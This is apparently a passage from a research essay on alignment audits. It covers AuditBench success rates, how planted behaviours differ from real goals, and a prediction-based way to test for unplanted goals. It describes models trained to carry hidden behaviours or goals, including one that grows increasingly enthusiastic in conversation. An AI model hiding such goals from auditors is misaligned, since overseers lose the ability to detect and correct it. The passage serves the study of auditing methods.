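The way researchers plant a behaviour seems to greatly affect how often an investigator finds it. Averaged over all the tools, AuditBench's investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which kind is more like a future model with a goal of its own, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

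Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative, because a tool that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is reasonable for rules about a few facts but less certain for goals, since a goal that a model uses in many situations might leave more traces than a rule it learned for one kind of question. The maze network, for example, had at least eleven grids that tracked the cheese.

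Many of the planted behaviours are also not goals. One of AuditBench's models becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and an auditor who correctly reports this has described a habit. The goal in Anthropic's game is a better example for future tests to follow, because it predicted behaviour that nobody had trained. An auditor could check for a goal that nobody planted in the same way, by proposing a goal, using it to predict what the model will do in situations that neither training nor the audit covered, and then running the model in them.
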